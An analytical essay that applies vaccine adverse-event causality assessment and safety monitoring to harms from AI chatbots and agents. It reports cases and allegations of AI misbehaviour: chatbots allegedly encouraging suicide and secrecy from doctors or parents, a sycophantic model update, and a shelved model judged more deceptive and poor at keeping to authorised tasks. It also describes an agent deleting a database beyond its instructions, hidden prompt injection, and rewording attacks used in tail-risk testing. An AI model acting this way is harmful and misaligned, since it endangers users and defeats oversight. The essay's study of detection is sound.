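| Unclassifiable | Essential information is missing |

Suppose a woman develops Bell's palsy ten days after CoronaVac. The committee would look for other causes of facial weakness, such as a stroke or an ear infection. If it found none and accepted the Hong Kong studies, it would choose "consistent". If it found none but considered evidence from one city too weak, it would choose "indeterminate" and mark the case as a possible signal.

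A case can be classed as "consistent" even when the vaccine probably didn't cause it. If a vaccine is known to raise the risk of a disease by a fifth, cases within the risk window that have no other explanation are classed as "consistent", but by the formula each has only a 17% chance of being due to the vaccine.

A committee's conclusion about a case can also change without new information about the patient. WHO gives the example of narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, after the swine flu vaccine Pandemrix. Before researchers established the link in 2010, a committee would have called a case coincidental or indeterminate, but now it would probably attribute it to the vaccine. The first cases of a new harm are needed as evidence to discover it, so committees should not treat them as closed. WHO therefore wants countries to keep every case in a database, including those that nobody could classify.

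### What can settle a case

Sometimes an investigation finds a clear alternative cause. A British teenager died after an HPV vaccination, and the post-mortem found a malignant tumour in her chest. In India, people blamed a Japanese encephalitis vaccine for a 2007 outbreak of brain disease in children. Investigators later concluded that the children had probably eaten poisonous beans.

Laboratories can most often prove that a vaccine caused a harm when the vaccine is live, because they can find the vaccine virus in the patient. Among 630,157 people who received a vaccine containing a live mumps strain called Urabe, doctors suspected that the vaccine had caused at least 311 cases of meningitis. In 96 of those cases, laboratories grew the vaccine strain from the fluid around the brain.

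This kind of proof is impossible with an inactivated-virus vaccine unless the manufacturer failed to kill the virus. That happened in the United States in 1955, when incompletely inactivated polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories paralysed 56 people and killed 5, by WHO's count. (The manual calls it the oral vaccine, but it was the injected one.) For a suspected allergy, doctors can test the patient's reaction to each ingredient, but no test can show that CoronaVac caused a particular case of Bell's palsy.

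Recurrence after another dose can also be strong evidence. One patient developed Guillain-Barré syndrome three times, each within weeks of a tetanus vaccination. This would be extremely unlikely to happen by chance in an ordinary person, but less so in someone prone to relapses, so it matters whether the patient also had attacks at other times. Doctors rarely get this evidence because they avoid repeating a dose after a serious reaction.

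### How often reviewers disagree

*Causality assessment of adverse events* (Loughlin, Klein and Jakob, 2012) describes a study in which five experts reviewed each of 100 VAERS reports, covering 108 adverse events. At least three of the five chose the same category for 83% of the events, which is a fairly loose standard of agreement, since two could still dissent. They settled the rest by telephone. They classed 3 events as definitely caused by the vaccine, 22 as probably caused, 22 as possibly caused, and the majority as either unlikely to be caused by it or unrelated.

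In a stricter test, Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017) had pairs of reviewers judge 48 suspected drug reactions by two methods (*Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*). Both reviewers chose the same category in 71% of cases with WHO's system for drugs, which relies on overall judgement, but in only 46% with a flowchart developed in Liverpool. One question that caused trouble was how likely it was that the patient's underlying disease was responsible. The odds that a doctor would answer "low" were five times those for a pharmacist. Individual reviewers also kept the same leanings across both methods, one towards "probable" and another towards "unlikely".

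Practice helps reviewers agree. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* describes three experts who missed their target for agreement in a first trial, discussed their differences and then reached a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. But reviewers who have learned to interpret the rules the same way may still make the same mistakes.

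### Compensation without proof of cause

No-fault compensation avoids most of these arguments. The National Academies' *Adverse Effects of Vaccines* (2011) reports that the US Congress set up a compensation programme in 1986, after manufacturers said that court awards threatened their survival. A tax on each vaccine pays for the programme.

The programme publishes a table of injuries and the period after vaccination in which each must begin. For seasonal influenza vaccine, the version adopted in 2017 includes anaphylaxis within 4 hours and Guillain-Barré syndrome that begins 3 to 42 days after the dose. Someone whose illness fits the table doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it, although the government can refuse to pay if it shows another cause. Anyone with a different injury, or one that began outside the listed period, has to prove that the vaccine caused it.

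This simplicity means the programme also pays some people whose illness was a coincidence. In the invented example from the first section, 10 million people had a vaccine and 22 developed a nerve disorder within six weeks. The vaccine caused 10 of those cases, but nobody can tell which 10. Paying all 22 people $250,000 each would cost 55 cents a dose, compared with 25 cents for paying only the 10.

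A similar table for chatbots could not rely on timing. About 108,000 suicides would be expected among OpenAI's users every year even if chatbots caused none of them, and paying $250,000 for each would cost $27 billion a year. A workable table would have to list something visible in the logs, such as a reply that encouraged suicide shortly before a death. A table for agents would be easier to write, because it could list events such as the deletion of files that the user had told the agent to leave alone.

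### A suicide after long chatbot use

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, an encyclopaedia article on the case. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm.

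On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI published a blog post describing safeguards it hoped to improve. In its formal answer in November 2025, it denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken the terms of use by bypassing its safeguards.

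No court has yet decided who is right. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits, including the Raines' (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August, another judge approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

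A committee using WHO's procedure could easily establish the exposure and the death, but it would have trouble with the first group of questions. If Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years, a committee that read the flowchart literally might class his death as coincidental. But suicide usually has several causes, and an earlier risk doesn't rule out that the product contributed. WHO accepts this for seizures, which can result from a fever caused by the vaccine together with a child's existing tendency to have them. California's courts likewise ask whether a product was a substantial factor in the harm, and it need not be the only one.

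The committee would then ask whether chatbots can cause suicide. The mechanism is plausible, but no population study has measured the effect. There is also no clear risk window after months of use, and no body of evidence against a link. The most likely outcome is "indeterminate", which a scientist can accept, but a court has to find for one side.

Both sides cite Adam's chat logs, but the logs can't show whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had replied differently or had never existed. His parents say in their complaint that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and OpenAI counts more than 100 suggestions to seek help. Both figures could be correct without settling that question. An investigator could feed the same messages to a more cautious model and read its replies, but nobody can find out how Adam would have answered them. The most useful evidence would probably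 be the order of events, such as whether he had a plan before he mentioned suicide to ChatGPT, and whether he was about to tell someone when it discouraged him.

A case filed in October 2026 may be easier to judge. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) reports that the parents of Bowen Wan allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medicine and told her to hide it from her doctors. If the allegations are true, the chat log would contain the plan, and pharmacy records and blood tests could show whether she followed it. Doctors already know that stopping such medicine can bring on fatal seizures, so answering "Can it?" doesn't require a study of chatbots. The defence could still argue that she would have stopped anyway, or that she died of something else.

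### An agent's unauthorised action

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy up a test database, and the agent deletes the customer database instead. The agent's log contains the command and the time, and the database's own log shows the same command arriving from the agent's account at that moment. This match is about as convincing as finding the vaccine virus in a patient, and there is hardly any background rate because customer databases are rarely deleted otherwise. Anthropic could likewise identify Claude as the source of the false tip to the Philadelphia police because the transcript contained the message.

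It is harder to determine why the agent did it. WHO's subdivisions of "consistent" help in identifying possible causes. The model may be prone to such mistakes, like a vaccine with a known side effect, or one release may be faulty, like a bad batch. The company may have given the agent access it didn't need or written unclear instructions, much as a nurse might give the wrong dose. An attacker may also have hidden instructions in a file that the agent read.

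Investigators can test these explanations by restoring a copy of the system and running the task again, which is impossible with a patient. Suppose the agent deletes the customer database in 30 of 1,000 runs with the company's original instructions, and in 3 of 1,000 with clearer ones. The relative risk is 10, so the probability that the unclear wording was responsible is (10 − 1)/10, or 90%. This estimate comes from repeating the disputed case itself, unlike the figure for Bell's palsy. It's still approximate, partly because 3 is a small count.

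### What makes AI cases harder to trace

Agents and chatbots generate text partly at random, so a prompt that once produced a harmful reply may not produce it again. If a model makes a certain mistake 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 50 reruns will not show it. A provider that fails to reproduce a harmful reply in a few attempts has not shown that the user invented it.

The model may also no longer be available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the lawsuits, from ChatGPT in February 2026. Even with a saved copy, a fair rerun needs the instructions, filters and stored memories in use at the time.

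One AI product may contain several models. A chat assistant can send easy questions to one model and hard ones to another, while a third checks the replies. An agent may hand parts of its work to other agents, perhaps from other companies. WHO's rule of assessing each vaccine separately works less well for such products, because each model's output becomes the next one's input, and an error that is harmless in itself may lead a later model to take a harmful action.

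People also misuse AI systems deliberately, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did. Misuse affects who deserves the blame more than whether the product contributed. Someone who tricks a chatbot into helping with a fraud is a cause of the fraud, but the chatbot may also be a cause if the person could not have committed it without that help. To judge this, investigators would need to know how much help a search engine or another chatbot would have given.

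Finally, the victim may never have used the system. One of the coordinated lawsuits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Live polio vaccine can also harm bystanders by spreading from a vaccinated child, but a laboratory can identify the strain. ChatGPT left no such trace on Soelberg's mother, so investigators can learn of any role it played only from her son's conversations with it. Someone harmed by a stranger's use of a chatbot would not know whose logs to request.

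### Records that would have to be kept

Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators need the organisational history of an incident as well as the technical one, and warn that the memory systems of current agents may not be good enough for tracing what happened. For the cases above, the minimum would be roughly this:

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Every message and action, with times, including documents and memories the model received | What the system did, and what it was responding to |
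| The version of each model, with its instructions, filters and randomness settings | Which component produced the harmful output |
| Working copies of retired models and their tools | Whether the system would do the same again |
| The agent's permissions, and who granted or changed them | Whether the mistake lay in the set-up |
| Safety warnings, and what staff did about them | What the provider knew before the harm |
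| Design changes, risk assessments and approvals | Whether the fault followed from a decision |
| Logs from the affected website, database or device | Whether the action had the effect claimed |

Storing all of this for every user would be a serious intrusion, and many people delete conversations because they are private. A compromise would be to keep technical records for all conversations and save the full text only after a safety warning or a complaint. That text would have to be kept for years. The Raines sued four months after their son's death, but California allows two years for a wrongful death claim, and a family may not discover the conversations for a long time.

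## Deciding when to act, and who decides

Someone has to decide what to do about a suspected harm, usually before investigators have finished testing whether the product causes it. For a vaccine, the choices range from monitoring it more closely to taking it off the market. AI providers have similar choices and can often carry out or reverse them much faster.

| Choice | Vaccine example | Equivalent for an AI system |
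|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | More studies of low platelets after hepatitis A vaccine | Reading more of the flagged conversations |
| Warn | The FDA's 2021 label warning about myocarditis after mRNA vaccines | A notice to users or business customers |
| Restrict | Offering a vaccine only to people over 50 | Switching off a feature for teenagers |
| Pause | Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, 2021 | Going back to the previous version during an investigation |
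| Withdraw | RotaShield, 1999 | Retiring the model |

The pause and the withdrawal in the table are useful to compare because the numbers behind them are public. RotaShield contained live, weakened rotavirus, and the Johnson & Johnson vaccine used a modified adenovirus to carry a coronavirus gene into cells. Neither was an inactivated vaccine, but officials would weigh the same things for one.

### RotaShield

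RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In its trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a bowel blockage that occurs when one part of the bowel folds into another, compared with 1 of 4,633 controls. Chance could explain that difference. The FDA licensed the vaccine in August 1998, the label listed intussusception as a possible reaction, and the CDC watched for it.

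By 7 July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception, a bowel blockage, after rotavirus vaccination. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* estimates that infants had received 1.5 million doses by June, and that 14 to 16 of them would have developed the blockage by chance in the week after a dose. VAERS had received only 11 reports of cases within that week, so there was no excess. But VAERS misses many cases, and two other sources suggested a higher risk. At Kaiser Permanente in northern California, the rate in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, based on a single case, compared with 45 in unvaccinated infants. In Minnesota, the rate in the week after a dose was 292, based on three cases.

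The CDC wrote that the data "suggest but do not establish" a causal link. It still recommended postponing the vaccine until November, because better data would arrive within months and the rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country. Infants would lose very little protection by waiting, so weak evidence was enough to justify the delay.

Larger studies then confirmed the link. The CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* puts the extra risk at one or two cases per 10,000 infants. In October the CDC's Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, stopped recommending the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

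### The benefit forgone

A National Academies committee later used RotaShield as a case study, comparing leaving the vaccine on the market with withdrawing it. Withdrawal would prevent further side effects from the vaccine but lead to much more rotavirus illness, some of which would occur either way. The committee's report, *A Risk-Characterization Framework for Decision-Making at the Food and Drug Administration* (2011), cites a best estimate of 55,000 rotavirus hospitalisations a year in the United States, and 20 to 40 deaths.

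If all of the roughly 4 million babies born in the United States each year had received RotaShield, it would have caused 400 to 800 bowel blockages a year. In trials it prevented almost all rotavirus hospitalisations, so it would have kept roughly 70 to 140 infants out of hospital for each blockage it caused. The blockages would have cancelled out the lives saved only if about 1 in 20 had been fatal. All 15 infants whose blockages were reported to VAERS recovered, although eight needed surgery.

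By these numbers the vaccine did more good than harm even in the United States. The advisers probably gave extra weight to harm a vaccine does to a healthy baby, and American hospitals could save nearly every child with rotavirus. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* calls the withdrawal prudent for a country with so few rotavirus deaths.

In poorer countries the balance was very different. Rotavirus killed an estimated 600,000 young children a year worldwide, or about 46 for every 10,000 births. If the vaccine had prevented only a quarter of those deaths, and every bowel blockage had been fatal because no surgeon was available, it would still have saved 11 or 12 children for every one or two it killed. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* acknowledged that the decision might not suit countries with more of the disease.

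But those countries didn't get the vaccine, and *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* argues that this may have led to millions of deaths over the following decade. That figure assumes a fast and wide rollout, which was unlikely, though even limited use would have saved many children. Replacements were licensed after another eight years of research, according to *Rotavirus Vaccines*. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that these also cause intussusception, in about 1 to 6 infants per 100,000. Health authorities kept recommending them because the benefits were larger than this risk.

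*The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012) observes that people regularly cite RotaShield as evidence that American safety monitoring works. The monitoring found the harm within a year, but its findings could not determine whether another country should accept that harm.

### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On 13 April 2021, the CDC and the FDA recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six women developed both low platelets and blood clots in the veins that drain the brain. The combination is so rare that six cases were alarming, whereas 15 bowel blockages among vaccinated infants had looked normal. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reported 15 confirmed cases of clotting with low platelets in 7.98 million doses by 21 April. Of the 15 patients, 13 were women aged 18 to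 49, and three had died.

ACIP compared the benefits and harms of a million doses:

| Group | COVID-19 deaths prevented in a month | Clotting cases expected |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–49 | 6 | 7 |
| Women aged 50 and over | 394 | 1 |
| Men aged 18–49 | 6 | 1 |
| Men aged 50 and over | 471 | 0 |

These figures compare the vaccine with no vaccine, but many Americans could wait for an mRNA vaccine instead. What they would lose is the protection they would have had in the meantime. If a fifth of clotting cases are fatal, a million doses given to younger women would cause about 1.4 deaths (7 × 0.2). The same doses would prevent 6 deaths a month, or 0.2 a day, so a week's wait for another vaccine would cost about as many lives as the clots. For women over 50, the vaccine would prevent 13 deaths a day and cause 0.2 in total. A delay of about 20 minutes would cost as many lives as the clots.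 (This is a rough calculation, since protection takes time to build up and vaccination also protects other people.)

ACIP also considered limiting the vaccine to people over 50. Over six months, that would have avoided 24 of the 26 expected clotting cases. But in the CDC's model, far fewer people would have been vaccinated, and between 532 and 1,178 more would have died of COVID-19. Local health departments were also relying on this single-dose vaccine for homeless and housebound people, who are hard to reach twice. On 23 April, ACIP voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning. The four who voted against wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women.

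The pause reduced the share of people willing to have this vaccine from 49% to 19%, although surveys disagreed about whether it put people off COVID-19 vaccines in general.

The evidence kept changing after the vote. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) reports 54 cases and 8 deaths in 14.1 million doses given by the end of August. Of the 54 patients, 39 had been vaccinated before the pause, and ACIP knew of fewer than half of those 39 when it voted. Women under 50 were 87% of the early patients but 48% of the final total. Excluding them from vaccination would have prevented about half of the cases, not nearly all of them, as it would have seemed from the early cases.

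In December 2021, ACIP voted 15 to 0 to prefer the mRNA vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's. It still considered the Johnson & Johnson vaccine better than none, but mRNA vaccines were now plentiful, so people lost almost nothing by taking one of those instead.

### Who watches and who decides

The CDC's Immunization Safety Office does much of the monitoring. During the pandemic, a group of independent experts reviewed its data and reported to ACIP, which recommended how to use each vaccine. The FDA controls licences and labels. Most of the people who look for harms therefore do not decide whether a vaccine's benefits outweigh them.

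In 2025 the National Academies reviewed the CDC's vaccine safety office at the agency's request (*CDC's Vaccine Safety Monitoring Office Performed Well During COVID-19 Pandemic*, 2025). They praised the office's work but noted that it had not fully explained in public how it chose which signals to pursue, postpone or drop. Their main concern was independence, because the CDC also promotes vaccination. Staff responsible for promotion helped to clear the office's papers for publication, and the CDC centre that runs immunisation programmes provided some of the office's money.

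The National Academies had no evidence that any of this had distorted results, but they worried that many people believed it had. They recommended keeping the office separate from any unit that promotes vaccines, publishing its study plans, and promptly releasing its findings, including those that show no harm. They also recommended that promotional offices be told about papers before publication on a "notification only" basis, with no power to delay them.

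Those recommendations guard against pressure to make vaccines look safe. In 2025 and 2026 much of the pressure was to make them look unsafe. For example, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, demanded that a journal retract the Danish aluminium study, and its editor refused. CSPI's *The Straight Shot* (2025), a newsletter from an American consumer group, pointed out that Kennedy could have consulted specialists in vaccine safety or asked the National Academies to examine the method. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Aluminium and vaccine safety*, quotes the *BMJ*'s editor, Kamran Abbasi, who did not expect the journal's new systematic review to end the argument either.

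Kennedy could not force a retraction because he had no authority over the Danish researchers or the journal, but he does have authority over ACIP. CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026) reports that the administration revised the committee's charter twice in the spring of 2026, leaving Kennedy in control of its membership and meeting dates. In May, President Trump ordered the CDC and ACIP to treat a health department assessment as a "guiding resource" for the childhood vaccine schedule. A later CIDRAP update, *Welcome! Everything is fine…except there is still no ACIP quorum*, reports that the committee did not have enough members to vote. Stobbe's *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (2026) reports that decisions had stopped by September.

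In 2021, ACIP met the day after the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations began. If a similar signal had appeared in September 2026, VAERS could still have picked it up, but ACIP, which would normally weigh it against the vaccine's benefits, was not making decisions.

Officials can also announce a harm without showing their evidence. In November 2025, Vinay Prasad, a senior FDA official, wrote in a memo that COVID-19 vaccination had killed children. According to the preface to Morris's paper, published a month later, the FDA had not yet revealed the sources and methods behind that conclusion.

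### Rolling back, releasing in stages and shelving

A provider that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every user within hours. Vaccine makers can't do this with doses they have shipped, and Wyeth had to ask for all doses of its RotaShield vaccine to be returned, according to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. Pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine did not remove the risk for people who had just received it, because symptoms began 6 to 15 days after the dose. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, all users stopped receiving that version's replies, though some may have kept beliefs it had encouraged.

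Rolling back an update also usually loses little, since the previous version still works. Acting on a signal makes sense when p × H is greater than B, where p is the probability that the harm is real, H is the harm avoided by acting and B is the benefit lost. Suppose an update has a 10% chance of causing 50 serious injuries a week. Leaving it in place means an expected 5 injuries a week, and few updates do enough good to justify that. A provider should therefore roll back on much weaker evidence than regulators would want before pausing a vaccine. It should require stronger evidence if the old version has a serious security flaw or if the update prevents injuries.

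A staged release limits harm before anyone has evidence of it. If an update injures 1 user in 100,000 in its first week, giving it to all of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users would injure 12,000 people, while starting with 1% of them would injure 120. The provider still has to notice those 120 before it moves to the next stage, which will be difficult if the same injury is common among people who don't have the update.

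Shelving a model avoids all public exposure. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

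This was more like a vaccine failing its trials than like the withdrawal of RotaShield, because the public had not yet used the model. Users kept the older models and waited only a few weeks for a newer one, so they lost little. OpenAI probably lost some revenue, and its decision is evidence that a provider will sometimes accept such a loss. But the company set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and different managers could have decided otherwise based on the same test results.

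### Weights that nobody can recall

A company loses these options once it publishes a model's weights, because it can't switch off the copies that other people run. It can issue a warning or a corrected version, but anyone who wants the faulty version can keep using it, because weights, unlike vaccine doses, don't expire.

Abraham and colleagues describe the difference central control makes. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its tests at once, and regulators knew which company to contact. But people had copied deepfake software thousands of times from GitHub, a site for sharing code, before any authority tried to control it. In their analysis of 296 deepfake incidents, the adjusted level rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. They link the rise to two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but that explanation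 is doubtful because both appeared only in 2023.

They also found that incidents fell after TikTok changed its policy on deepfakes in 2020, but not after the later EU AI Act or international declarations. They conclude that rules work when they apply to a platform that the material has to pass through. This is plausible, but the database held very few deepfake incidents in 2020, so any fall is hard to interpret. A company that intends to publish a model's weights needs most of its safety evidence beforehand, because it will have few ways to respond to a signal that appears afterwards.

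### Six phases of an AI incident

Abraham and colleagues want officials to place each type of AI incident in one of six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. "Endemic" means incidents continue at a steady rate. Harms in the first two phases might need only passive monitoring, while rapid expansion or an unmitigated endemic harm would need immediate investigation.

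A regulator with fifty kinds of harm to watch and a small staff could use the phases to decide where to look first. They are less useful for deciding whether to pause a product, because the rules don't consider how severe the harm is or what good the product does. They assign a phase based only on how the number of incidents compares with that harm's own average and on the trend over three months. Under these rules, the six clotting cases of April 2021 would probably have been a "rare occurrence" that needed only watching.

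The labels can also be misleading. A harm that continued at the same rate for years would be average and stable, so under the rules it would be labelled "endemic and mitigated" even if nobody had done anything about it. Something similar happened with deepfakes. Under the rules, the period after March 2022 was mitigated, but Abraham and colleagues changed the label to unmitigated because they knew of no measure that had reduced the underlying risk. The change was sensible, but it was their judgement, not the rules, that put deepfakes among the harms that need immediate investigation.

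In February 2025, the rules classified self-driving cars as being in "rapid expansion", a phase defined by incidents rising faster than use. Abraham and colleagues attribute this result to growth in the number of cars. Incidents per mile appeared to be falling, although that trend could be chance. A regulator who relied on the label might have cracked down on an industry that was becoming safer. Abraham and colleagues leave the thresholds for action to future work, and suggest setting them by weighing the consequences of a false alarm against those of a missed harm.

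### Auditors and the people inside

An AI provider's safety staff work for the company that holds the evidence and whose product they may need to stop. This tie is closer than the one at the CDC that worried the National Academies.

Outside auditors may loosen it somewhat. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI). Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. The companies will also choose their own auditors, whereas a vaccine maker doesn't choose who searches the Vaccine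 Safety Datalink. The auditors' effect will depend largely on whether they can see raw logs, publish what they find and report to someone who can stop a release.

Outsiders also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications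 about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Without the investigation's findings and the messages to METR, outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate. A company has secrets to protect, including its users' conversations, and an employee could mishandle them while raising a genuine concern. But other researchers may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's question, even if OpenAI's account is correct.

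Providers could reduce that problem by adapting the "notification only" rule. Safety staff would tell managers before sending a finding to an agreed evaluator, but would not need permission. Each provider would list in advance the few things staff may not send, such as model weights or users' names, and an outsider would settle disputes about the list.

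## Rare harms that counting past cases will miss

Most of the methods described so far detect a harm through the people it has already hurt. This works when the first cases are few and appear early. Three killed-virus vaccines from the 1950s and 1960s failed with little or no early warning, and AI systems could fail in similar ways.

### Vaccines that made a later infection worse

Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) is a leading cause of hospital admission in young children. Between 1965 and 1967, American researchers tested an RSV vaccine called Lot 100 on children as young as two months. Its makers killed the virus with formalin and concentrated it with alum, an aluminium salt, according to *Neonatal Calf Infection with Respiratory Syncytial Virus*. Children received two or three doses, one to three months apart.

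The children tolerated the injections well and produced antibodies, but the harm appeared only when they later caught RSV. *Respiratory syncytial virus* gives the results of two trials. In one, 69% of the vaccinated children developed pneumonia, compared with 9% of the controls. In the other, 80% of the vaccinated children needed hospital treatment, compared with 5% of children who had received a vaccine against a different virus. Two vaccinated children died, aged 14 and 16 months. Dillard, Saldivar and colleagues (2026), in *Vaccine-Associated Enhanced Respiratory Disease*, caution that nobody can firmly attribute the deaths to the vaccine, because RSV also kills unvaccinated children.

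Formalin had probably changed the shape of the protein that RSV uses to enter cells. The antibodies then stuck to the virus without stopping it, and the immune response inflamed the lungs. The aluminium's role is unclear, since aluminium salts worsened such inflammation in some animal experiments and improved the outcome in others. The reaction occurred only in children under two who had never had RSV.

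Even perfect monitoring in the weeks after each injection would have found nothing unless RSV was circulating. Animal experiments could have revealed the problem, but the researchers had not infected the vaccinated animals with RSV. Later experiments that did so produced the disease in several species.

A killed measles vaccine, then licensed in the United States, had a similar effect. When vaccinated children were exposed to the virus in outbreaks, sometimes years after their injections, up to 60% developed atypical measles, with high fever, inflamed lungs and an unusual rash. A six-week risk window would have missed these cases. But children who received the live measles vaccine before they were exposed never developed the condition. The delay therefore left time to protect people if someone knew of the danger and had a record of who had received the killed vaccine.

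This kind of failure has also happened since the 1960s, with a live vaccine. Dillard and colleagues describe Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine that raised the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had the disease.

### Live virus in the Cutter vaccine

In April 1955, Cutter Laboratories supplied aluminium-free polio vaccine that still contained some live virus. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted 204 cases of polio and 11 deaths. Of the cases, 79 were in vaccinated people, 105 in their families and 20 in other contacts. WHO's lower count, given earlier, appears to cover only vaccinated people. A later CDC review put the total at 260, according to *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*.

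| Cutter lots used in school clinics | Injections | Cases, including contacts | Cases per 100,000 injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6039 and 6058 | 44,000 | 67 | 152 |
| Five other lots | 228,000 | 31 | 14 |
| Two other lots | 37,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the live virus had been spread evenly through the vaccine, the first two lots would have produced about 14 cases instead of 67. Most vaccinated patients fell ill 4 to 14 days after the injection, and about two-thirds of those with paralysis developed it first in the injected limb.

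By 27 April, doctors had reported only six cases, but these had appeared so soon after the injections that some epidemiologists already expected 100 to 500 among vaccinated children. On 7 May, after more than four million injections of vaccine from all manufacturers, the Surgeon General recommended suspending polio vaccination nationwide. New lots went out from 13 May under revised safety standards, and officials began to tabulate cases by lot so that they would notice two cases from the same lot in different states.

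The contaminated batches had passed compulsory safety tests (*Vaccine Hesitancy*). *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of a history of the incident, lists several causes, including the testing scheme and a process for killing the virus that the manufacturers did not fully understand.

### The same patterns in AI systems

Like the harm from Lot 100, some AI failures need a trigger that tests may lack. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model reword each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways that weren't meant to trick the models being tested. They then estimated how likely several small models were to give a harmful answer. For one question, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of answering harmfully with the original wording and a 28% chance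 with one of the rewordings. A tester who tried only the original wording would almost certainly have thought the model safe on that subject.

Harms that take years to appear resemble atypical measles. Suppose a chatbot damages some people's mental health only after two years of weekly use. ChatGPT's weekly users increased about sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025, so at most about a sixth of those using it at the end of 2025 could have used it every week for that long. Dividing the number of cases by all users would therefore understate the eventual risk by a factor of at least about six.

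A faulty model update resembles a contaminated batch, except that it can reach every user within hours. Other companies build products on the same models, so a fault can also affect people who have never heard of the provider. The 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users spread this way. Users noticed it quickly because it was obvious, but a subtle fault would spread just as fast.

### A hundred cases a year, or ten thousand at once

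Two products can harm the same number of people on average and still need different monitoring. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and that it seriously harms an average of 100 of them a year. If the failures are independent, each user has a yearly risk of 1 in a million. Alternatively, the provider might release 50 updates a year, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing a fault that harms 10,000 people before anyone removes it. The average is again 100 a year:

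50 × 1/5,000 × 10,000 = 100

| | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number harmed per year | 100 | 100 |
| Typical variation from year to year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a year without harm | practically zero | 99% |
| Chance of ten years without harm | practically zero | 90% |
| Average time to detect a doubled risk by counting | about a month | about 900 years |

The last row uses the sequential test described earlier, which on average detects a doubled risk by the time about 9 events would normally have occurred. If failures are independent, each injured person counts as an event, but if they come from shared faults, the event is a faulty update, which normally happens only once per century.

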